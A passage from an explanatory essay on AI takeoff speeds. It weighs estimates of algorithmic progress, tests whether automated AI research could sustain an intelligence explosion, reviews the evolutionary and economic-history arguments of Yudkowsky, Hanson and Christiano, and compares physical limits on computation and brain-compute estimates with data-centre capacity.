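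Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms vary for similar reasons. They usually give the factor by which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls in a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates by Ho, by Whitfill, and by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Chan and colleagues use another estimate, that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
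|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, small models | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, largest models | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages | 3.5 times |
| Chan and colleagues | Training efficiency | about 6 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages | 10 times |

Over five years, the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress would give an eightfold improvement and the highest a hundred-thousandfold one. Researchers can't observe this progress directly, so they work out how much better models should have become from extra computing power alone and credit the rest to algorithms. The result therefore depends on which stages of development they include and on the size of the models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains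 when computing power is plentiful than when it is scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. While computing power keeps growing, progress in algorithms looks rapid and steady. If it stopped growing, even much better algorithms would soon make no difference, and a forecast based on estimates of r from the earlier years would wrongly predict a runaway loop.

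### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test of whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must then bring at least a doubling of research effort. In Epoch's data, models with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Research effort must therefore at least double with each 4.5-point rise, or grow by roughly 15% per point.

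The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only human tasks, which are one part of research.

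This is evidence against a self-sustaining loop during that period, but the margin is not large. If r were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 10%, and the estimated gain of 9% would almost reach it. If the newer and larger models in Epoch's data also had better algorithms, then computing power contributed less to their scores, and the threshold should be higher than 15%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from little help to a great deal. The doubling that Anthropic's staff have since reported, from about 6 times to 12, would meet the 15% threshold if the models improved by no more than 4.5 points in between, though METR has a low opinion of those reports.

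The calculation also shows why a doubled pace does not imply a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's research sped up while the company was rapidly adding resources, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. Even steady growth in computing power can matter, because it can keep AI researchers from running out of machines for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' test concerns what would happen if such growth stopped. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that AI could not yet create its own successor but might soon be able to.

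### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that governments should prepare for one anyway. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They also include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had already argued that software alone could drive an explosion. The list shows that the idea has moved into the mainstream of AI research, although several authors work for companies that are trying to automate that research.

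Chan and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better systems. They estimate how large that workforce could become from the capacity of OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives 20 million AI researchers, which they treat as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Leading companies now employ thousands of people in research. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it excludes the computers needed for experiments.

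The paper then calculates how quickly full automation could speed up progress. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. With the same figures, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must fail soon after the tenfold speedup, if not before.

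A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work and gained from every new colleague. More likely, the estimate includes some of the effect of growing computing power. With λ held to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still very fast, but if r is below 1 it would never happen.

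To estimate when automation will arrive, Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI completes half the time. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. In spring 2026 the horizon was at least 16 hours. If it doubled every three months, roughly its pace since 2024, it would exceed 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or about four years of one person's work. If it doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would reach only about six weeks of work. Both calculations assume that progress on well-defined test tasks carries over to research, and the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

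The paper calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. It says productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though newer systems are probably getting close. It has no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs would matter, and little on which tasks will resist automation. It adds that AI might become superhuman in a few areas long before it does so in general, which would give society more time.

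Their recommendations to policymakers are:

1. Obtain visibility into how far companies have automated AI research, for example by requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors.
2. Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period and methods for verifying international agreements.
3. Prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, defences against misuse and safeguards on how governments themselves use AI.

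Someone who expects the feedback loop to stall has as much reason to want better data as someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

Steady exponential progress is a straight line on a graph of the Epoch index. A single speed-up, such as the arrival of reasoning models, makes the line steeper once, and it then continues straight. A self-sustaining loop would keep making it steeper. So far METR has found one bend at Anthropic, in about October 2025, but a year of data with such a wide confidence interval is not enough to tell whether the line after it is straight or curved.

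Continued acceleration would not be enough evidence on its own, since a company can also accelerate progress by adding resources ever faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and a change like that could speed up research for a while whatever the value of r. Separating the effect of r from the effect of added resources requires figures that only the companies have, namely how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures, and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

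The clearest sign would be progress in algorithms that kept speeding up while staff numbers and computing power stayed flat. Companies are unlikely to run that experiment on purpose, but a shortage of chips or electricity could create similar conditions. If the acceleration faded when computing power stopped growing, that would suggest the growth in computing power had been sustaining it. If the improvement were confined to code that AI can easily test, it may be only one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues predict.

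The evidence might not come early. Chan and colleagues calculate that the first three doublings of software efficiency after full automation would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. An analyst who waited for all three before calling it a trend would wait more than ten months, and by then research would be going more than twice as fast as at full automation.

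## Do evolution and economic history point to a sudden jump?

Measurements of AI research cover only a few years, so people on both sides have also looked to much longer records. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on their shared blog, with Yudkowsky drawing on the history of life and Hanson on the history of the world economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the debate is iconic among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. Both expected intelligent machines to break with the past, but they disagreed about which past events resemble such a break, and so about how it would unfold.

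### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's post *The first world takeover* begins with a universe in which nothing improved. Stars formed, burned and died, and a star that burned unusually long did not make the next star any likelier to do the same. Life began, in his account, through these steps:

1. Some things made other things more likely. Stars led to planets, planets to pools of water, and the pools to the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.
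2. In one pool, a chain of this kind closed into a loop. Perhaps a strand of RNA helped to form copies of itself, or perhaps each of several chemicals helped to form the next, and the last helped to form the first.
3. The pattern became common. If the chance of finding it in a given place was originally one in 10³⁰, ten billion copies would raise that chance to one in 10²⁰.
4. Some copies contained errors, and a few of these were better at copying themselves. They spread and produced errors of their own.

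The last step matters most to Yudkowsky, because it started a search that built on its own results. He calls such a search optimization, a process that hits small targets among an enormous number of possibilities. Any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the first replicators together, but it involved no such search. All life descends from those replicators, including animals such as squirrels, which an observer who knew only stars and rocks would have had no reason to predict.

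Yudkowsky's second case is the human brain. Natural selection works slowly. By the standard formulas he uses, a mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of becoming universal. When it succeeds, it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals learn too, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Humans pass on what they learn and can apply it to almost anything, so their inventions accumulate far faster than useful genes do.

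In both cases, however, the search process hardly changed. Genes evolved, but the rules of mutation and selection stayed the same, with rare exceptions such as the arrival of sex, and science did not change the human brain. An AI that redesigned itself would also change the search process. Yudkowsky therefore compared the importance of its arrival only to that of the dawn of life, though he added that he was not extrapolating from one to the other.

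He could hardly have done so. One reader of the post understood him to mean that, if the origin of life is any guide, almost every detail of the present universe will prove irrelevant to what comes next. But this argument relies on one past event to show that past events are poor guides. The origin of life supports the more modest conclusion that a new kind of search can break a trend without any warning in the earlier record. It doesn't support a fast takeoff, because life remained microscopic for most of its history and animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first cells.

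### From chimpanzees to engineers

Human evolution is a better source of evidence, because it is recent and left fossils. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the usual argument. Our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time their descendants had language, art and science and dominated the world. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a larger prefrontal cortex, but its overall layout is much the same. If such a modest difference in brains separates chimpanzees from a species that has landed on the Moon, a modest improvement to an AI might also have enormous effects.

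Yudkowsky argues more carefully that intelligence does not get much harder to improve as it rises. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much larger than an ape's, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later step should have taken much longer. Evolving from apes to humans also took only about a fourfold increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one.

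He finds another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the energy for something else, such as its immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Economists know a similar effect from lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

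However, nobody can measure how much more intelligent each fossil species was than the one before. Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger as hominids came to rely more on their brains to compete. If so, later improvements could have been harder without taking longer. Yudkowsky replies that this is only a partial explanation, because mutations with very small benefits usually disappear, so each improvement must have brought a meaningful benefit. He concedes that a small mental advantage might have been unusually beneficial, for example in competition for mates, and that an AI trying to improve its own design would not get this added benefit.

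Yudkowsky's own reading of the fossil record supports exponential growth for a self-improving system, but it doesn't clearly support a growth rate that keeps rising. He describes the growth of hominid brains as linear or slightly faster, and accepts that stronger selection could explain the acceleration. In 2008 he wrote that if steady outside pressure produces steady gains, a system that uses those gains to improve itself grows exponentially. In the fixed-hardware model, this is the case where r equals exactly 1, and the growth rate would keep rising only if returns were higher than that. Exponential growth could still be very fast, since developers can build a new system in months, while a human generation takes 20 or 30 years.

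### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply to the hominid argument in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution selects for surviving offspring, not usefulness, so chimpanzees were never selected for building technology. A trait under selection usually changes gradually, but a by-product can change very suddenly. Knowledge was such a by-product, because teaching a skill does little for the teacher, and selection does not favor a trait for benefits that only reach distant descendants.

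AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise smoothly, so that systems a little weaker than the first superintelligence would already be transforming the economy. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives an analogy in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post by Richard Ngo. A physicist who needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity may learn it in a fraction of the time a beginner would take. The physicist's ability in algebra would jump suddenly, while their ability in physics would rise steadily. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would show no such jump.

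Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims and doubts both. He gives about a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He doubts it because culture may become useful abruptly, whatever evolution selects for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before one gets it wrong, compared with about 20 at 95% and about 100 at 99%. A species whose copying improved only slightly could therefore start accumulating knowledge much faster. One commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others. A species slowly getting better at copying might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, so its culture would grow gradually.

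Ngo is more sceptical of Christiano's other claim, that developers will always pursue simple changes that make AI much more capable, and thinks it is about 30% likely to be true. Developers may spend years on the wrong approaches while computers improve. When they find the idea they had missed, they can run it immediately on many powerful machines, so capability jumps.

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are not useful engineers mainly because their abilities are not general enough. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping flint and outwitting rivals, yet those brains could also master nuclear physics. He inferred that a fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up many fields at once, and that AI developers might find a similar change. In his view, a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees,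 for example, have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also doubted that weaker systems would add much to economic output, because regulation delays their use. Designing a vaccine can take a day, for example, but getting it to patients takes far longer.

So far, AI progress has fitted Christiano's account better than the comparison with chimpanzees. Models that still fail at whole research projects have probably helped Anthropic to improve its systems about twice as fast, and nothing like that preceded human technology. A jump could still come later. Yudkowsky described the language models of 2021 as broad but shallow, and a small change that gave them depth could still have a large effect. Human evolution is one example of such a change, but we cannot tell from one example how common they are or whether AI research is close to one.

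### Brains or culture?

Another reply to the hominid argument is that better brains explain only part of human success. People with brains much like ours have existed for around 300,000 years, and for about 97% of that time nobody farmed. People went from foraging to engineering in the last few thousand years mostly because of what they had learned from one another.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, partly because they did not know how to prepare a local plant properly. They were as intelligent as the people who lived there but lacked their knowledge.

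Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies a similar argument to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas. In other species, he writes, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Humans gained a way to pass on what they learn as well, and AI systems already benefit from this because developers train them on an enormous amount of recorded human knowledge. If the human jump came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AI would not get the same jump just by becoming more intelligent.

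Yudkowsky accepts that people owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to their numbers and communication, but he argues that both depend on the brain. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also suspects that humans have only just started to accumulate knowledge well, and that AI systems, which could copy entire skills, might do it much better.

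He then raises the objection that the first 1% of perfect sharing might be worth more than the other 99%. On this view, a thousand people who share a little could outdo 100 million who share nothing, yet a thousand who share everything might still lose to 100 million who share a little. He replies that if nearly all the gains came from crossing the first threshold, it is hard to explain why such large gains followed the printing press, which came thousands of years after writing.

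Like Chollet's argument, the reply from culture undermines the idea that one somewhat better brain would far surpass civilization. But it also gives some reason to expect a different kind of jump. Human culture began to advance rapidly when a population learned to share and keep what its members discovered, and a large population of AI systems that instantly shared every discovery would do this far better. The size of such a jump would depend on how many copies were running, how much they could usefully learn from one another, and how intelligent each copy was.

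### The lineage that succeeded

Intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. However rarely it evolves, anyone who studies the question will belong to a lineage in which it did.

Yudkowsky explains the effect with locks, drawing on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock takes at least ten hours on average. A few lucky people will open all five. Even if one lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, these people will have spent about the same time on each, because they succeeded only by being lucky with both, so we can't tell from their times which lock was harder.

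By the same reasoning, the time life took to get past a very unlikely step does not show how unlikely it was, but such steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The origin of life and the appearance of complex cells might have been steps of this kind. Another is unlikely to have occurred between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, because only a few million years separate them. Yudkowsky concludes that this last stage was about as easy as it looks. He adds that a step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. For example, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely useful, but engineers can plan the whole wheel before they build it.

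This answers the objection about difficulty, but a simpler objection is that people discuss human evolution because it led to technology. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and elephants certainly do, yet neither built a technological civilization. A fair estimate of how often a growing brain leads to a jump would have to include these cases.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson looked for precedents in economic history. His mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) described the past as a series of "modes", each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. The economy was then doubling every 15 years, and he thought it might enter a mode within about 50 years with a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted three modes, "hunting", "farming" and "industry", to estimates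 of world output over two million years. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, about a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives Hanson's doubling times. The last row of the table applies the two earlier increases in speed to the industrial figure.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
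| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The industrial figure is the growth rate of the new mode alone. The whole economy grows more slowly because it still combines farming and industry. Using the 15-year doubling time from Hanson's earlier post instead gives a next doubling time of about three to five weeks. By 2008, he estimated it at between a week and a month.

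If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67 million times in a year. But if the new mode followed Hanson's pattern and ended after output rose a few hundredfold, it would last only about eight doublings, or four months. Factories and power stations could hardly multiply that fast with anything like today's methods, so the forecast assumes an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work and quickly build more machines. Hanson thought the first such machines would be emulations of human brains. That now looks less likely, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, but his growth figures don't depend on it.

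Hanson's model also suggests that some transitions are smoother than others. He estimates that farming could replace hunting but that industry complemented farming, so the slower farming sector still mattered and the industrial revolution was more gradual. AI might also complement older sectors rather than replace them, since it may have to work with slow-growing mines and power grids.

### What a few transitions can establish

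Yudkowsky objected that treating brains, farming, industry and AI as examples of one thing almost assumes the conclusion. Hanson replied that he was using concepts that economists had developed and tested over decades. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who argue from precedent keep choosing different precedents. Kurzweil picked Moore's law, while another writer put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which has ever come true. Yudkowsky added that farming and industry both relied on ordinary human brains, so their growth rates are weak evidence about an economy run by something else.

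Hanson's forecast extends a pattern of just two ratios, which give little idea of how much the next one might differ. The oldest data are also very rough. Hanson started from a series in which Brad De Long had combined estimates of world output with older estimates of population, and he revised the prehistoric population figures. Nobody recorded what foragers produced, so the early part of the series is essentially a guess about how many people were alive. Other researchers have fitted a single, smoothly accelerating curve to the same long history, and on that view there are no separate modes. Hanson himself wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in 2008 he estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

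The precedents count against the belief that growth must stay close to its recent rate. In 1700, growth had been slow and steady for thousands of years, but it was about to speed up. However, the precedents give no reliable probability that AI will cause the next break, and they are an even worse guide to how long it would take. Complex animals took billions of years to evolve from the first cells, and the human lineage took about six million years to get from an ape's brain to a modern one. Farming spread over thousands of years, and the industrial revolution took several decades to transform even Britain, where it began.

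The economic transitions were fast relative to the growth that preceded them. If the industrial revolution took a century, that was about a ninth of the time a farming economy took to double. If today's economy doubles in 15 years, a ninth of that is about 20 months, which agrees with Hanson's 2008 estimate that the next transition would take a few years at most. This calculation assumes that transitions speed up in proportion to the economy, an assumption based on only two cases. No past transition took less than decades, so anyone who expects a takeoff within weeks has to explain how AI would improve itself that quickly.

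## How far above human minds could a machine go?

The strong claim is true only if a takeoff ends far above human intelligence, however long it lasts. Nobody can measure how intelligent a mind could be. But engineers know roughly how fast and how large a machine could be, and physicists have worked out limits that no machine can pass. Both the engineering estimates and the physical limits allow far more computation than a human brain carries out. It is harder to say how much more intelligence that computation would produce.

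### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

1. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
2. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
3. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that humans cannot manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

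*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's third chapter, compares the chapter's three forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

The argument that machines could think much faster than people starts with the speed of their components. According to Bostrom, electronic components work about ten million times as fast as neurons and can exchange signals about two million times as fast. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps millions or billions.

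Existing AI systems have a much smaller speed advantage over people. People speak two or three words a second, while a chatbot often writes several dozen. The whole system is slower than its components because each word takes a long chain of operations and the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's numbers from memory.

A very fast mind would also find the rest of the world slow. At 10,000 times human speed, a two-second pause in a conversation would feel like five and a half hours, and a six-month drug trial like 5,000 years. Bostrom suggests such a mind might cope by working in virtual surroundings or through a very small body. Its speed would help most with problems that need only thought, such as proving a theorem.

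Fast signals would also let a machine be large. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres in that time, so data centres in several cities could exchange signals as quickly as the two ends of a brain. But a faster-thinking machine would have to be smaller to keep its internal delays equally short relative to its thoughts. If it thought a million times as fast as a brain, it would have to fit within 30 centimetres.

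The main advantage for a collective is copying. Training an engineer takes more than 20 years, whereas sending a trained one-terabyte AI system over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* points out that each copy could start with everything its predecessors had learned. Copies could also share memories and might share goals, so they would need much less of the bargaining and supervision that human organizations need.

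More minds do not always help, though. The guide notes that someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times as soon, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. When every step of a task depends on the last, a group can't save time by dividing it, but a fast mind can work through the steps in turn.

Science may be an extreme case. In a comment on the guide, one reader says he compared four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blames limited attention, since scientists can read only a small part of what their colleagues publish. A physicist replies that the easy experiments have already been done, which is also Thorstad's explanation.

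The first reader's data are informal, and a list of "significant" advances may only have room for a fixed number per decade. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about machines. AI systems that shared memories would have much less trouble keeping up with one another's findings, but they would still face harder experiments.

Quality is the hardest form to define. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Humans recognize a face at a glance because a large part of the brain specializes in vision, but no part specializes in computer code, so they have to reason through it slowly. An AI could have specialized machinery for both. Its developers could also save a copy, change the original, test the result and undo the change if it failed, which isn't possible with a human brain. In his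 essay, Bostrom wrote that better designs and learning methods might matter more than speed or memory. The guide adds that it isn't obvious what it would mean for one mind to have ten times the quality of another.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could build the other two, so all three could eventually do the same things. This is plausible for speed and numbers, but for quality it assumes that enough human-level thinking would reveal how to design a better mind, which is close to Chalmers's second premise.

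### Limits from physics

The best-known limit on the energy cost of computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM. In 1961 he argued that erasing information always produces some heat. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The laws of physics do not let the lost distinction simply vanish. It passes into something that nobody keeps track of, such as the random motion of nearby molecules, and so warms the surroundings. The least energy this takes is

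k × T × ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters first measured heat on this scale from a single bit in 2012.

Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which.

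A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough power to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits, but the most efficient current circuit design erases about 512. Twenty watts could therefore power roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ such multiplications a second.

Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation in reversible steps, meaning that each step's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. Such steps have no minimum energy requirement. A reversible computer would need extra memory to store intermediate results and extra time to undo them, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary machines. Erasure reaches Landauer's minimum only when it happens very slowly, and it uses more energy the faster it happens.

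Speed has a limit of its own. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considers a computer that has a mass of one kilogram and the volume of a laptop. Quantum mechanics sets the shortest time in which a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. A computer with energy E can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the mass of the kilogram counts as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. (That is four times the limit at the top of Freitas's scale of brain efficiency.) Dividing the energy among many parts that work in parallel does not raise the total.

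Lloyd gives two reasons why real laptops are so much slower than the physical limit. Nearly all of their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. A machine at the limit would have to free that energy and still control it exactly, even though its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd does not guarantee that engineers will ever build one. Still, machines could improve on brains by many powers of ten before this limit mattered.

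### How much does a brain compute?

Comparing a machine with a brain requires estimating how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) spoke to more than 30 experts and tried several methods of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He counts floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

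His main method counts events in the brain:

1. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. A simple model needs one operation per signal. Allowing up to 100 covers more detailed models of the synapse and several theories of how it learns.

The result is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He bases the 10²¹ figure partly on Landauer's limit, which caps the number of bits the brain can erase with the energy it uses. Most of the experts he asked about it doubted that matching the brain could take more operations than that number of erasures, though physics alone doesn't rule this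 out.

The count could be far too low. If a faithful model had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrived, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for that alone. A neuron's branches may also do complicated processing that simple models leave out.

The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to a computer chip, as if he did not know how it worked. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, so one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip performs only about 10¹⁴, so this method overestimates its power by a factor of 200,000. It may overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way, since brains seem to use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent one quantity.

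As a check, Carlsmith looked at programs that recognize objects in photographs, a job that occupies part of the visual cortex. One such program needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second to label ten images a second, roughly the human rate. Scaling up to a whole brain gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, depending on how much of the cortex one assumes the program replaces and how much it still has to improve. Carlsmith admits that he made these assumptions up, so the agreement with his main method only weakly supports that method's estimate.

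### A data centre and eight billion brains

The strong claim compares a superintelligence with civilization, so the relevant baseline is the combined computation of all human brains. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second.

The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a common unit for AI hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives its advertised rating as about 15,800, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That works out to about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 16-bit numbers. One H100 therefore has about as much raw computing power as one human brain, by Carlsmith's central figure.

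According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and can supply its computers with 1,246 megawatts of electricity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of about a million H100s and can supply 824 megawatts. Each site therefore has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s per gigawatt, which can perform 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. The next table compares a one-gigawatt data centre with humanity, using Carlsmith's central figure and the two ends of his range.

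| Operations per second in one brain | In eight billion brains | Brains matched by one data centre | Data centres needed to match humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 120 million | about 70 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | about 6,700 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 12,000 | about 670,000 |

A single data centre might thus match the population of a large country, a large city or a small town, depending far more on the estimate for the brain than on the estimate for the computers. Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The rows of the table, by contrast, span a factor of 10,000.

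At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips together had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, this would match 20 million brains, or one for every 400 people. On the lowest estimate, it would already match the brains of a quarter of humanity.

These differences matter less over time if computing power keeps growing. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site would match all human brains in a little over seven years, based on the central figure. If the brain were 100 times easier or harder to match, the date would move by less than four years.

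But the pace probably can't last that long. With today's chips, 6,700 data centres would need about twice the electricity the world produces. The largest site that Epoch AI lists as under construction is in Wisconsin and should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, less than double the capacity of Colossus 2. Most further growth at a single site would have to come from better chips.

Physics leaves plenty of room for those. A gigawatt data centre uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. A 16-bit multiplication in the circuit design mentioned above erases about 2,000 bits, for which Landauer's minimum is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so present hardware uses over 100,000 times the minimum. At that minimum, 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second would take about 50 megawatts, compared with 160 gigawatts for the eight billion brains themselves. No law of physics restricts computation on this scale to brains,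 but no known technology comes close to the minimum, because real circuits use extra energy for speed, reliability and moving data.

The comparison overstates the computing power available on both sides. Chips often run below their peak ratings because they are idle or waiting for data, and Carlsmith stresses that a machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Most of the eight billion human brains are asleep, keeping a body upright or busy with other things at any given time. A data centre that matched even 12,000 brains and could put all of them to work on one problem would be comparable to a large research institute.

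### From computation to intelligence

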